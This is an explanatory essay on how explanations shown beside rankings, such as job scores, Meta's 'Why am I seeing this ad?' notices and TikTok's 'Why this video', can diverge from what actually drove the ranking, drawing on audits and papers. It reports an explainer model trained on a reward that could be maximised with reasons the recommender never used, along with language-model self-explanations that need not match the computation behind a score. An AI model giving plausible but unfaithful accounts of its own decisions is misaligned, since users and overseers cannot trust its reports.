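# When a ranking system's explanation is produced separately from the ranking

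## How a ranking and its explanation come to follow different logic

Ranking systems set the order in which people see jobs, adverts, videos and products, and in which recruiters see applicants. The core component is the ranker, a model or more often a chain of models that scores items or people and sorts them. Many systems also show a reason beside the result, such as "matches your skills". That reason often comes from an explanation module, which is separate from the ranker. The module produces a post-hoc explanation, meaning one produced after the decision, for a model that wasn't designed to provide explanations. The two components can use different data and different rules, and users can't easily tell when they do.

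### From the full catalogue to the final order

Large platforms hold too many items to run their best model on all of them. Google's developer documentation describes a common design with three stages: candidate generation, scoring and re-ranking. On YouTube, the candidate stage cuts billions of videos to hundreds or thousands, and a scoring model then picks the ten or so that a viewer sees. Re-ranking adjusts the result for business aims. *E2E-GRec* (2025) lists diversity, fairness and monetization among them.

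Candidate generation usually works by similarity. The system represents the user and every item as a list of numbers and keeps the items whose numbers are close enough to the user's. According to *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025), this stage favours recall over precision, which means it lets in some irrelevant items to avoid losing relevant ones. It still loses some relevant items. If it drops a job, the scoring model cannot rank that job, and an explanation of the jobs on the screen will not mention it.

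*MUSE* (2025) describes display advertising on the Chinese shopping site Taobao, where the whole process typically has to finish within a few hundred milliseconds. About a thousand candidates reach the ranking stage, where the model uses up to 100,000 of a single user's past actions. *Scaling Up Efficient Small Language Models Serving and Deployment* (2025) describes a similar process in LinkedIn's job search, where a retrieval layer collects a broad pool of jobs and a small language model then scores each one against the search query, together with data about the job and the member.

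A ranking score often combines what suits the user with what earns the platform money. *Trading off Relevance and Revenue in the Jobs Marketplace* (Pourbabaee, Sheng and colleagues, 2025), a paper from LinkedIn, describes a job score with two parts. The first is the employer's bid multiplied by the estimated probability of a click. The second is the job's estimated relevance to the seeker multiplied by a weight, which the platform can set differently for different groups of seekers. If the first part counts for too much, less relevant jobs rise because their employers bid more, an effect called bid dominance in the paper. Because the weight can vary, two seekers with equally relevant results could see the same two jobs in opposite orders, and someone writing an explanation would not find the reason in the adverts or the seekers' profiles. In online shops, the platform's commission can play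 a similar role to the bid. *The Power of Linear Programming in Sponsored Listings Ranking* (2024) describes a marketplace that ranks items using both its commission on each one and the predicted chance of a purchase.

### Why companies add the explanation afterwards

A neural ranker computes its score from a very large number of learned weights, none of which corresponds to a sentence a job seeker could read. Engineers can build a ranker that is interpretable from the start, but Salmeron and Arévalo (2026), in *Spectral Biclustering-Driven Scalability for Post-Hoc Explainability in Recommender Systems*, note that such models often predict less well. *Learning Post-Hoc Causal Explanations for Recommendation* (2020) says that a system that combines recommending and explaining can become too complex to explain anything, whereas a separate explanation module keeps its noise out of the recommender.

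The careful post-hoc methods run the ranker many times on altered inputs, or retrain it, and Salmeron and Arévalo warn that doing this for every recommendation can cause prohibitive delays. A company that must return results within a few hundred milliseconds therefore always has a reason to choose a fast explanation over a well-tested one.

Companies also have reasons to leave some factors out of an explanation. *Deceptive AI Explanations* (Schneider, Meske and Vlachos, 2020) lists several incentives for untrue explanations. A truthful account might let competitors reconstruct the system. A shop gains from any explanation that increases sales, even an untrue one. An insurer might illegally use health data and omit it from the reasons it gives. These incentives do not show that a particular company acts on them. Some commercial factors are also disclosed. The job site Indeed, for example,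 tells employers that paid Sponsored Jobs get premium placement in search results, though the text beside a given job may not tell job seekers this.

### Four ways for the two to diverge

The simplest explanation module has a fixed list of sentences and a rule for choosing one. *Explainable Recommendation* (2018), a survey of the field, gives the example of a shop that selects a product with a sophisticated hybrid model and then displays a simple statistic, such as "70% of your friends bought this item". The statistic can be correct even if the model never used the friends' purchases. Meta's well-known "Why am I seeing this ad?" notices have a similar design. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (2022), some post-hoc methods do not consider the recommendation model at all.

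A more fluent explanation module uses a second model to write the text. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) discuss generators trained on explanations written by people, and conclude that these generators are not guaranteed to reflect the reasoning of the model they explain. Their training favours sentences that resemble human ones.

In *Shielded RecRL*, Tiwari and Chauhan (2026) froze a book recommender and used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher reward, to train a language model to explain the recommender's choices. Half of the maximum reward depended on length, with a target of 40 words. Another 30% depended on relevant keywords, drawn from the book's genre, themes and author and from the reader's history, and 20% on complete sentences and punctuation. Nothing in the reward compared the explanation with the recommender.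 The recommender had learned from readers' past choices of books, so the language model could earn the maximum reward by citing a theme that the recommender never received as input. Tiwari and Chauhan report 22.5% more clicks with the explanations, but they simulated the clicks.

The module can also fit a surrogate model, a simple model that approximates the ranker, and present the surrogate's logic as the explanation. This at least ties the reasons to the ranker's behaviour, but only as closely as the surrogate matches it. Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues (2021), in *Adherence and Constancy in LIME-RS Explanations for Recommendation*, examined a surrogate method for recommenders and found that it depended so strongly on the model being explained that they would not call it accountable for its explanations.

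The same language model may both produce a ranking and explain it. For example, a recruiter pastes in a résumé, the model scores it 7 out of 10, and the recruiter asks why. The model's reply is a self-explanation, meaning the reasons a language model gives for its own judgment. The model generates this reply from the résumé, the prompt and the score, and the reply can be sensible without retracing the computation that produced the score.

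Some evidence suggests that better-sounding self-explanations are also truer. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) compared GPT-4o's ratings of how good explanations looked with a measure that swaps a model's internal values between runs to find which ones matter. The two rose together, but the paper urges caution because its sample was small. Even a solid correlation would give the recruiter little basis for deciding whether to believe a particular explanation.

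### Two jobs, worked through

Suppose a job board ranks by a formula with three inputs, each between 0 and 1 (the numbers are invented):

score = 0.5 × predicted click + 0.3 × employer's bid + 0.2 × skill overlap

| Term | Job A | Job B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted click (weight 0.5) | 0.9, worth 0.45 | 0.4, worth 0.20 | +0.25 |
| Employer's bid (weight 0.3) | 0.8, worth 0.24 | 0.2, worth 0.06 | +0.18 |
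| Skill overlap (weight 0.2) | 0.2, worth 0.04 | 0.9, worth 0.18 | −0.14 |
| Score | 0.73 | 0.44 | +0.29 |

Job A comes first, and the explanation module prints beside it: "Recommended for your matching skills."

We can check that line with a counterfactual test, in which we change or remove the factor that the explanation gives as the reason and see whether the ranking changes. If we delete the skill term for both jobs, A still leads, 0.69 to 0.26. Its lead grows from 0.29 to 0.43 because skill overlap is the only term on which B does better. If we instead keep the original formula and lower A's predicted click from 0.9 to 0.1, A falls to 0.33, B stays at 0.44, and the order flips.

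The test can miss a factor that mattered. Removing the click term for both jobs, instead of lowering it for A alone, leaves A narrowly ahead, 0.28 to 0.24. Setting A's bid to zero also leaves A ahead, 0.49 to 0.44, although the bid supplied 0.18 of its lead. Someone who looked only for a flip in the order would conclude that the bid played no part, yet the same bid would decide whether A ranked above a third job with a score of 0.60. A flip is therefore good evidence that a factor mattered, but the absence of one is weak evidence that it didn't, so a tester who can see the scores should check those too.

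An explanation can be false, incomplete, or true but nearly irrelevant to the ranking, and these failures are easy to confuse. "Recommended for your matching skills" is false as an account of why job A outranks job B. "Recommended because you are likely to click on it" would be true but incomplete, since it leaves out the employer's payment. "This job asks for Excel, which is on your profile" may be true of job A but have almost nothing to do with its rank.

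Some research would allow facts like the one about Excel as explanations. *A Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (2022) warns that post-hoc explanations may not reflect a model's internal working, yet asks only that explanations give "faithful facts about the model or the item", which the Excel line does. Other work checks explanations against the user. *Beyond Factual Correctness* (2026) looks for explanations that are factually right but clash with the user's known preferences, and *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (2025) compares generated reasons with those consumers reported. Both checks are sensible for a shop, but an explanation could pass both and still misstate why the ranker placed an item where it did.

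### What the measures measure

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what drove the ranker's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to its reader, whether or not it is faithful. The line about matching skills is plausible because job seekers expect skills to count, but it is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this combination possibly the worst case for decisions with serious consequences, as when a judge relies on a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

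Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that human opinion cannot measure an explanation's faithfulness, because a person able to judge it would already understand the model and not need an explanation. Showing that people decide better with explanations than without does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a program that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

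An explanation is complete if it covers all the factors that mattered. Fidelity is a measured score of how well an explanation agrees with the ranker's behaviour under a stated test, and it depends heavily on which test is used. Albarelli, Lucchese and colleagues, in *On the Application of a Common Theoretical Explainability Framework in Information Retrieval*, describe a method for search engines that measures fidelity as the share of pairs (this document above that one) that the explanation preserves. *Explainable Recommendation* reports another method that measures it as the percentage of items the explanation model can explain at all, which is closer to coverage than to truth. In the example above, a surrogate that ranked by the employer's bid alone would put A over B and earn a perfect score on that pair, even though it ignored the largest term in the formula. Schneider and colleagues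 make the same point about hiring, where a candidate's qualifications may be enough to predict the decision even when gender also influenced it.

Counterfactual tests on working recommenders give mixed results. In *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration*, Barkan, Schein and colleagues (2025) compared ten methods that explain a recommendation by pointing to items in the user's history ("because you watched these films"). They deleted the items each method pointed to, ran the recommender again and checked whether the original top recommendation stayed in the top five. With four films deleted and a neural recommender, it stayed in 64% of cases under the best method and 93% under the worst. The range was 91% to 99% with a simpler recommender on the same film data, and 46% to 76% with the neural recommender on music data.

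These figures undercut the idea that a short list of reasons accounts for a recommendation, but they do not mean that most of the explanations were false. A recommendation can rest on dozens of past films that each contribute a little, and deleting four leaves the rest in place. The best method, the paper's own, also had an advantage because it computes several candidate explanations and keeps the one with the highest fidelity score, which is close to what the test rewards.

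Salmeron and Arévalo ask a different question, which is what training data shaped the ranker. They delete groups of users and items from the data and retrain the recommender. An explanation given to a single user is seldom about that. *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* takes a third approach and starts from recommendations whose true causes the researchers know in advance, though it has only four cases.

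### What speaks for a separate module

Producing explanations separately keeps them from lowering the quality of the ranking. Tiwari and Chauhan's recommender scored 0.230 on a standard measure of ranking quality without explanations and 0.231 with them. An explanation module that doesn't rely on the ranker's internal workings will also work with almost any ranker, so a company can replace its scoring model without rebuilding the module.

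The alternative is less safe than it sounds, too. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that a claim of built-in interpretability needs the same testing as any post-hoc method, and they cite attention weights, the numbers by which a language model sets how strongly each word draws on the others. Researchers once read these weights as ready-made explanations, and later work cast doubt on that. Albarelli and colleagues calculate that the parameters behind the attention weights make up about 13% of BERT, a widely used language model, and judge explanations from them plausible but unfaithful. (A share of parameters is a crude yardstick, but it gives an idea of how much such an explanation leaves out.)

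A separate explanation module can be faithful if it gets the right inputs and someone tests it. This would be easy on the invented job board, where the module would receive the three weighted terms for A and for the jobs just below it. Before giving a factor as the reason, it would rerun the formula without that factor. It might then print, "You are likely to be interested in this job, and the employer paid to promote it." On a real platform, the module would also need records from candidate generation and re-ranking, because those stages also help determine which jobs appear on the page.

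Even then the sentence would be incomplete, because any explanation shorter than the model loses information. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for its use, given the model and the kind of input. A shopper choosing a novel can accept a less exact explanation than an applicant who wants to know why she ranked fortieth.

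## Meta's "Why am I seeing this ad?" notices

In 2014, Facebook began giving users a reason for each advert they see. A menu beside the advert leads to a notice headed "Why am I seeing this ad?", which lists factors such as the user's age, country and interests. Facebook's owner, Meta, now shows these notices on Instagram too. YouTube and X have similar notices for adverts, and TikTok has one for its videos. Researchers can check part of Meta's notices by buying adverts themselves and comparing the audience they asked for with the reasons users see.

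### Three processes behind an advert

*Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues, 2018) describes three processes that lead from a user's behaviour to the adverts she sees. First, Facebook collects data on what people do on Facebook and elsewhere, and uses it to infer attributes such as "Motherhood" or "New mover". Second, an advertiser chooses an audience by combining these attributes or by uploading a list of customers' email addresses or phone numbers, and sets a bid and a goal, such as reaching as many people as possible. Third, when a user is due to see an advert, Facebook holds an auction among the campaigns that could reach her.

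Facebook ranks adverts in an auction. The advertiser's choice of audience only determines which adverts can compete, much as candidate generation determines which jobs a scoring model can rank. Yet the notices that Andreou and colleagues collected described the advertiser's choice. In a typical notice, Facebook told the user that a company wanted to reach people interested in electronic music. Facebook listed the attributes it had inferred on a separate page, called Ad Preferences. The researchers left the auction for future work because an explanation would have to cover the matching algorithm, all the competing advertisers and all the available users.

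A notice about the audience can therefore be accurate without explaining the ranking. Suppose a bank and a furniture shop both target people over 25 in Berlin. A 30-year-old Berliner sees the bank's advert, either because the bank bid more or because the platform's model predicted that she would click on it. She reads in the notice that the bank wants to reach people over 25 in Berlin. This is true, but the furniture shop wants to reach the same people, so the notice doesn't explain why she saw the bank's advert instead of the shop's.

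### Buying adverts to test the notices

Andreou and colleagues asked co-workers and relatives to install a browser extension that saved the Facebook adverts they saw, along with the notices. Thirty-five people took part and supplied 26,173 adverts. These showed what the notices looked like, but the researchers could not tell which audiences the advertisers had chosen. So they ran 135 campaigns of their own for holidays in Saarbrücken and Nice, aimed at audiences that included their volunteers. Ninety-six of the campaigns reached at least one volunteer, yielding 254 notices from 14 people.

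To reach so few people, the researchers copied attributes from the volunteers' own Ad Preferences pages and often limited the audience to the small city where most of the volunteers lived. In other campaigns, they uploaded lists of public voter records or phone numbers and added the volunteers to them. They also bid about €25 per thousand views when Facebook suggested €7 to €8. The high bid was presumably part of the reason the volunteers saw the adverts, but the notices the researchers collected opened with ten kinds of reason, none of which concerned price.

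They judged the notices on five properties, all defined against what the advertiser had requested.

| Property | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Personalization | The notice depends on the user's own attributes | Yes: when a campaign accepted either of two interests, each volunteer's notice gave only the one that applied |
| Completeness | The notice lists every attribute that the advertiser used and the user has | No: at most one appeared as a definite reason |
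| Correctness | The advertiser really used every attribute in the notice | Not always: some notices suggested a location that the advertiser had not chosen |
| Consistency | Users who match the same attributes get the same notice | No violations: 61 of 65 adverts had identical notices for all the volunteers they reached, and differences between the volunteers accounted for the other four |
| Determinism | The same user gets the same notice for the same targeting | Mostly: about 3% of 12,144 adverts that a user saw repeatedly had more than one notice |

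Fourteen people are too few to estimate how often Facebook's notices failed in general, but enough to show that the notices could fail, since that takes only one wrong notice for an advert whose targeting is known. Even a notice that met all five standards could leave out the auction.

### How Facebook chose the reason

In 79 campaigns, the researchers targeted only users who had all of two or three attributes. Every notice included just one of them. To find out how Facebook picked it, the researchers varied the combinations. When the attributes were of the same type, such as two interests, the more common one appeared in all 52 notices, from 23 campaigns. For example, an advert for people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million) produced a notice about video games. Reversing the order in which the researchers entered the attributes made no difference.

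When the types differed, demographic attributes came first, then interests, then uploaded lists of personal data, and finally behaviour. The evidence for this order is uneven. Of the 61 campaigns that mixed types, 36 combined interests with an uploaded list, and only four combined a list with behaviour. Andreou and colleagues present the whole rule as suggested by their results, not proven.

Those 36 campaigns are also an example of what the rule concealed. The researchers had targeted the volunteers directly, by putting them on the list by hand, but the notices listed an interest instead. In a 2019 article in The Conversation, members of the team described an advert aimed mainly at specific people whose email addresses they had collected.

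An advertiser could exploit the rule deliberately. Facebook's behaviour attributes at the time included one for people whose activity on the site matched a "Hispanic multicultural affinity" and one for everyone who used Facebook on a mobile device, about two billion people. If an advertiser required both, the second would barely shrink the audience, but under the rule the notice would show it instead of the first. A Hispanic user would read that the company wanted to reach people who use Facebook on their phones, and would learn nothing about the criterion that separated her from most other users. Andreou and colleagues point out that if 90% of users have one attribute and 1% have another, the rare one is the better explanation.

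Exclusions did not appear at all. Advertisers could ask for people who lacked an attribute, but no notice in the whole collection mentioned such a condition, and three test campaigns with exclusions gave the same result. This matters because journalists at ProPublica had found that advertisers could exclude users by race from housing adverts. (Even a perfect notice would not help the people excluded, who never see the advert and so have no notice to open.)

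Facebook also withheld attributes from data brokers, companies that compile information from sources such as public records and loyalty cards. These attributes, which included income and net worth, made up 45% of the predefined attributes available to advertisers in the United States. In three test campaigns, the notice named the broker, Acxiom, but not the attribute.

The location problem was different because the notices contained too much. In the second part of most notices, Facebook told users that there might be other reasons and listed an age range, a gender and a place. The researchers specified no location in 65 campaigns, yet Facebook suggested in every resulting notice that the advertiser might want to reach people in or near the place where the user was. Andreou and colleagues call these notices misleading but not incorrect, since Facebook had hedged the claim. They doubt that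 anyone intended to deceive, and guess that Facebook's system filled in the user's own location when the advertiser left it blank. If so, a rule in the explanation module added a reason that was not in the advertiser's request.

About 97% of the 9,929 explanations collected from the Ad Preferences page, which covers the first of the three processes, were too vague to act on, such as "you liked a page related to" an interest, without naming the page. The researchers also created a fake account, liked 22 pages about politics and television, and found 27 inferred interests, all attributed to page likes. They saw no sign of error in this small check.

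### More reasons, and less targeting to explain

Facebook revised the notices in 2019. According to Search Engine Journal, they had previously given one or two of the most relevant reasons, and would now add details such as the interests or categories that led to the targeting. Facebook's *Understand Why You're Seeing Certain Ads* (2019) also announced sections of Ad Preferences showing which businesses had uploaded a list with the user's information and which advertisers had used such a list. This partly addressed the problem of the hidden lists, although users had to check a separate page to see them.

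Meanwhile, advertisers were specifying less about whom they wanted to reach. In 2022 Meta introduced Advantage+ audience, which finds users from past purchases, browsing and the behaviour of similar people, without requiring the advertiser to select any interests. An advertiser who uses it may set only a country and a minimum age. A notice that accurately reports those two settings fully describes the advertiser's request, but almost all of the selection happened in Meta's own models.

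In *Why am I Still Seeing This*, Castleman and Korolova (2024) looked for signs of this shift. They recruited 201 Facebook users in early 2024 and collected 3,868 adverts with their notices. Some of the adverts were clearly local because they mentioned, for example, a town or a local phone number. The notices for 67% of these local adverts gave only generic reasons, meaning age, gender, language or a location as broad as the United States. Another 17% listed an interest and 16% some activity, such as a visit to the advertiser's website. The generic reasons are surprising because one would expect a local advert's notice to refer to a local area, or at least to something the user had done online.

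Castleman and Korolova suspect, but have not shown, that Advantage+ is responsible. They did not buy the adverts, so they could not check what the advertisers had selected. Meta doesn't publish how many advertisers use the tool, and the notices don't mention it. A local business might have carelessly targeted the whole country and relied on ordinary delivery to find nearby customers, or it might have chosen a town that the notice then left out. The notice would be wrong about the advertiser's request only in the second case, and the study cannot distinguish the two.

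### Whether "See less" changes the adverts

The notices are also supposed to help people control their adverts. A user who reads that an advertiser wanted people interested in parenting can open the settings and mark that topic "See less". Facebook says she will then get fewer adverts about the topic and advertisers can't target her by that interest, though some related adverts may still appear. In effect, changing the setting tests whether the interest named in the notice affects which adverts she sees.

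Castleman and Korolova ran this test on two topics, parenting and body weight control, in three rounds about a week apart. Participants shared eight adverts in the first round and seven in each of the others. In the second round, the researchers asked a randomly chosen half of the participants to mark their topic "See less", and 74 people did so. The table shows the average share of adverts related to the topic, with loosely related adverts counted as half.

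| Group | Before | Just after | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parenting, marked "See less" | 16.3% | 10.8% | 13.9% |
| Parenting, control group | 13.0% | 12.3% | 19.1% |
| Weight control, marked "See less" | 3.8% | 6.0% | 11.4% |
| Weight control, control group | 2.9% | 12.0% | 16.1% |

Castleman and Korolova conclude that the setting is ineffective, but their results clearly show only that it did not stop the adverts. The share of adverts related to parenting fell by 2.4 percentage points among people who marked the topic "See less" and rose by 6.1 points in the control group. The share related to weight control rose in both groups, by 7.6 points among people who had asked for fewer and by 13.2 points in the control group. Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.229 and p = 0.129, before correction for multiple tests), but with at most 22 adverts per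 person, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

At the start, 141 participants had seen no adverts on their topic, so the researchers asked them to visit the websites of companies such as Pampers and WeightWatchers, which report visits to Meta. They repeated the request later in the study for those who still saw none. These visits made the test harder to pass because they gave Meta new evidence of interest. Castleman and Korolova argue that a request to see less of a topic should hold even if the person keeps browsing. That seems reasonable, but the results may not apply to someone who stops.

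The study also found a difference between groups of users who had marked "See less" for parenting. The share of related adverts rose slightly among women aged 25 to 45, from 15.5% to 18.3%, but fell from 18.7% to 4.1% among everyone else. After correction the p-value was 0.085, which passes the study's lenient threshold of 0.1 but not the more usual 0.05. This could happen if the delivery models inferred an interest in parenting from age and sex, which the setting does not change. The weight-control results do not support this explanation, since the increase was larger among people outside the groups thought likely to diet.

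### The "Your activity" section

Meta has tried once to describe the third process. *Increasing Our Ads Transparency* (Pavón, 2023) announced a section of the notice about the user's activity, alongside the one on the advertiser's choices. It summarizes by topic how the user's activity on and off Meta's services "may inform the machine learning models we use to shape and deliver the ads". Meta added the section to Instagram's main feed later in 2023, to Stories in 2024 and to Reels in 2025. Pavón, who directs privacy for Meta's advertising business, writes that outside experts and policymakers had asked for more openness about the role of machine learning.

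Castleman and Korolova describe the topics as the output of models similar to those that inform delivery. Pavón tells users that their activity may influence the delivery models but does not specify what selects the topics for a given advert. If the delivery models themselves supplied the topics, the notice would at least draw on the computation it explains. A similar model would be a surrogate, and Meta would need to measure its fidelity to the delivery models.

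*Algorithmic Transparency in Personalized Advertising* (Cai, Shenoy and Gupta, 2023), a talk by the engineers who built the section, lists three reasons this is difficult. The inputs to the advertising models are extremely complex, and the models connect activity to adverts in ways that are not intuitive. Several models also feed into one another under a complicated objective. Finally, the explanation has to be ready in one or two seconds, while the user is looking at the advert. A topic such as "travel" is at best a loose translation of what such a system computes. The talk's abstract mentions metrics that guided the work but gives no values, and neither does Pavón's post.

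Meta could test whether a topic mattered by removing the related activity from the models' inputs and rerunning the auction with the same competitors and bids. An outsider cannot keep these conditions the same, because rival bids and the supply of users change constantly. Someone who runs a controlled campaign can test the section on advertiser choices well, because she knows what she selected, but she doesn't know how Meta's models processed the advert afterwards.

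### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act has applied in full to online platforms since February 2024, and two of its articles concern explanations of adverts. Article 26 requires platforms to give each user "meaningful information" about "the main parameters used to determine the recipient" of an advert. Article 39 requires platforms with over 45 million users in the EU to keep a public repository of their adverts, including the main parameters used to target or exclude particular groups. Each advert must stay there for at least a year after it stops running. According to a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that accompany the law, repositories should include both targeting and delivery criteria.

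*A Year Under the DSA* (Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues, 2026) checked four platforms against these rules, using 48,511 notices that users in Germany had collected through the browser extension Who Targets Me. Facebook accounts for 38,011 of them, going back to 2017. The comparison between platforms uses 3,500 notices each from Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X, from September 2024 to March 2025.

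The researchers drew four criteria for notices from Article 26. A notice should be granular, giving actual values ("aged 18–24") and not only categories ("your age"). It should also attribute each criterion to the advertiser or the platform, disclose where the data came from, and be accurate. The researchers could score the first three from the wording of the notices, but they needed other evidence to judge accuracy. For repositories, they used the same criteria except the disclosure of data sources.

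Benzaamia and colleagues rated the wording as precise in 98.6% of explanation texts on Facebook and 99.6% on Instagram, compared with 76.8% on X. On YouTube, 98.9% of texts were broad, such as "Your activity". Instagram distinguished the advertiser's choices (56% of texts) from the platform's own inferences (33%). On X, 88.6% of texts referred to the advertiser and none to X's algorithms. The researchers judged Instagram's notices the best of the four platforms'.

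Castleman and Korolova found most of the notices for local adverts uninformative, but they were measuring something different from Benzaamia and colleagues. "Aged 18 and over, located in Germany" counts as precise for Benzaamia and colleagues because it contains values, while Castleman and Korolova would call the same notice generic because it fits nearly every adult in the country. Demographic and location reasons like these, together with reasons based on time, made up 89% of Facebook's explanation texts in the German data and about 65% of Instagram's.

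Pavón describes activity both on and off Meta's services, but of the Instagram texts about users' behaviour, 95.7% referred to activity on Meta's platforms and only 1.2% to activity elsewhere. Outside activity may seldom have mattered for these adverts, or the explanation module may favour activity on the platform, which users are more likely to remember and less likely to mind. The wording of the notices is not enough to tell which.

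Over the longer period, Benzaamia and colleagues found that Facebook's notices became clearer about who made each choice. Around the time of the law, the notices began to separate the advertiser's settings from the topics Meta inferred. But they say the notices also lost some specific values and no longer made clear where the data came from. As models did more of the targeting, the reasons became harder to connect with anything a user could recognize or change.

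### Two experiments on Google's services

Benzaamia and colleagues ran their controlled experiments on YouTube and in Google's advertising system, not on Meta. For YouTube, they created four new profiles: one logged out, one with personalized adverts switched off, one with personalization on but search history off, and one with both on. All four made the same 60 searches, such as "Rent a car", and 11 adverts appeared for every profile. For these adverts, the notices shown to the profile with both settings on consistently listed "Search Terms" as a reason, while those shown to the other three listed only the time of day and general location.

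If the search triggered the advert in every case, Google left out the main reason for three of the four profiles. This is the most likely reading, but the researchers had not bought these adverts and didn't know their settings. They kept only adverts that reached every profile, which may have favoured broad campaigns, some of which could have reached the logged-out profile by location alone. Running their own campaign, aimed at a single search term, would have been a stronger test.

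For the second experiment, the researchers bought a YouTube advert in France. They selected only the location, which is compulsory, and left Google's automatic optimization on. Google's public repository then listed location, demographic information and contextual signals as criteria chosen by the advertiser. The last two probably came from Google's optimization, in which case the repository attributes Google's decisions to the advertiser. If the optimization did not use them, the entry is wrong to list them at all. The researchers tried to repeat the test on X, but the company did not approve their advertiser account during the study.

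### Notices compared with the public repositories

Researchers can also check the notices against the repositories, since both should give matching reasons for the same advert. Benzaamia and colleagues found that Google's repository lacked 46.5% of the targeting attributes that users saw in its notices, and X's lacked 28.9%.

The Google figure covers just 189 adverts, about 6% of the YouTube sample, because Google provides no identifier that links a notice to a repository entry. Their notices listed 441 attributes, of which about 205 had no counterpart in the repository. Of those, 131 were the time of day, for which Google's repository has no field. Excluding time of day, the share of attributes without a counterpart falls to about 24%. A missing time of day is trivial compared with a missing interest, but 42% of the adverts whose notices cited the user's interests or behaviour had no corresponding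 entry.

The X comparison is more reliable, with 1,458 matched adverts, and the gaps there are more serious. Ninety-nine percent of the attributes about resembling an advertiser's existing audience were missing, as were 93% of those about uploaded customer lists and 68% of those about interests. When the notice and the repository both listed an interest, they often disagreed. One user's notice mentioned an interest in data centres, while the repository entry for the advert listed laptop and desktop computers.

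Meta's repository gives only age, gender and location, so it omits every other kind of reason by design. Across 580 matched Facebook and Instagram adverts, 453 of 1,598 attributes were missing. That is 28%, calculated from the study's published counts because it gives no headline figure for Meta, and is nearly the same as for X. Age and gender agreed in every case. Most of the missing attributes concerned users' interests and activity, which on Instagram nearly always came from the platform's own inferences. The recital covers delivery criteria as well as the advertiser's, so it would include these attributes even if Meta said they were not the advertiser's criteria.

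A mismatch shows that at least one of the two accounts is incomplete or wrong, but not which one. Agreement would prove little, since a company could copy the same incomplete list into both. Benzaamia and colleagues conclude that the repositories fall widely short of Article 39 and that many notices may fall short of Article 26. This is their reading of the law, and a regulator or court could define "main parameters" more loosely.

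### The defence that notices list only some reasons

Facebook never promised that its ad notices were complete, as the researchers acknowledged in The Conversation. The notices often began with "One reason you're seeing this ad" and added that there might be others. A 2015 Facebook help page did offer "an explanation of why you're seeing the ad", but by 2020 Facebook's wording was "different reasons", followed by examples of what it uses to choose adverts. There is also a sound case for short notices. Andreou and colleagues accept that a full list of reasons could overwhelm people, and that giving only the most important ones may serve them better.

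The defence answers the charge that the old notices were incomplete, but it doesn't justify how Facebook chose what to include. Readers of a short list will assume that it contains the reasons that mattered most, which is how Search Engine Journal described the old notices. The 2018 campaigns indicate that the choice depended on an attribute's type and on how many users shared it. That rule tends to select the least informative reason within each type, and an advertiser can manipulate it. The hedge about other reasons also doesn't excuse naming a location that the advertiser never selected, because users can't tell which of the possible reasons are real.

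It is unclear whether Meta still follows the old rule. Castleman and Korolova reproduce a notice that lists two food-related interests alongside age and country, so Meta no longer limits its notices to a single attribute. But they did not buy adverts, and Benzaamia and colleagues bought theirs from Google. Repeating the 2018 campaigns on Facebook today, with a rare attribute and a common one in each, would show whether Meta now lists both.

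In Europe, the defence also has to satisfy Article 26, which requires platforms to disclose the main parameters that determined who received an advert. A platform may leave out only the less important parameters, and the wording makes no exception for decisions made by the platform's own models. If a dentist in Bielefeld advertises to the whole of Germany and Meta's models show the advert mostly to people who live nearby, "aged 18 and over" and "Germany" accurately describe the dentist's settings, but they would be hard to defend as the main parameters that brought the advert to a user in Bielefeld.

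## TikTok's "Why this video" notices

In December 2022, TikTok began giving users reasons for individual recommendations. Its home screen is the For You feed, an endless series of videos that TikTok's ranker picks for each user. Users can open a video's share panel and tap a question mark labelled "Why this video" to read a short list of reasons. Researchers tested Meta's notices by placing adverts and comparing the notices with the audience they had ordered. They can't do this with ordinary TikTok videos, because no advertiser chooses the audience, so they use sock puppets, which are automated accounts whose whole history they know.

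### The stock reasons

TikTok's launch announcement, *Learn why a video is recommended For You* (2022), lists four kinds of reason: the user's own interactions (watching, liking, sharing, commenting, searching), accounts she follows or TikTok suggests, recent posts in her region, and popular posts there. Social Media Today noted at the time that the reasons "may include" these, so TikTok did not claim to give a full account.

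A reporter for the news site dot.LA tried the feature for about a week and a half. A video of a Christmas sangria recipe came with the explanations "you shared similar videos" and "this video is popular in your country". The reporter had sent recipes to friends, but "similar" could equally have referred to the festive song in the video or to its number of likes. Some videos had no notice, including one about an obscure fish that the reporter particularly wanted explained.

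### The 2024 audit

*Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* (Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou, 2024) tested the notices with sock puppet accounts, which collected a large set of recommended videos and any notices TikTok provided with them. According to *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025), a later attempt to repeat several TikTok studies, some of the accounts did not engage with videos, while others liked, shared or followed. Mousavi and colleagues then compared each notice with the video's metadata and the account's activity to judge whether the reasons were accurate and how much they covered.

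Some generic reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country", appeared in every notice. They may well be true, since location had a strong effect on the feed when Mosnar and colleagues ran accounts from several countries. But a reason given for every video cannot explain why a user got this one instead of another popular one. Some of the videos may also not be that popular, because feeds tend to move towards niche videos as TikTok learns a user's tastes. In the 2025 experiments, the average play count fell by about 70% between the first 125 videos and the last 125 for accounts that spent longer on videos about set interests.

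The personalized reasons were worse because some were false. TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of all the videos it recommended to one account that had never posted a comment. If that percentage includes videos without a notice, the share among notices was higher.

### What a contradiction proves

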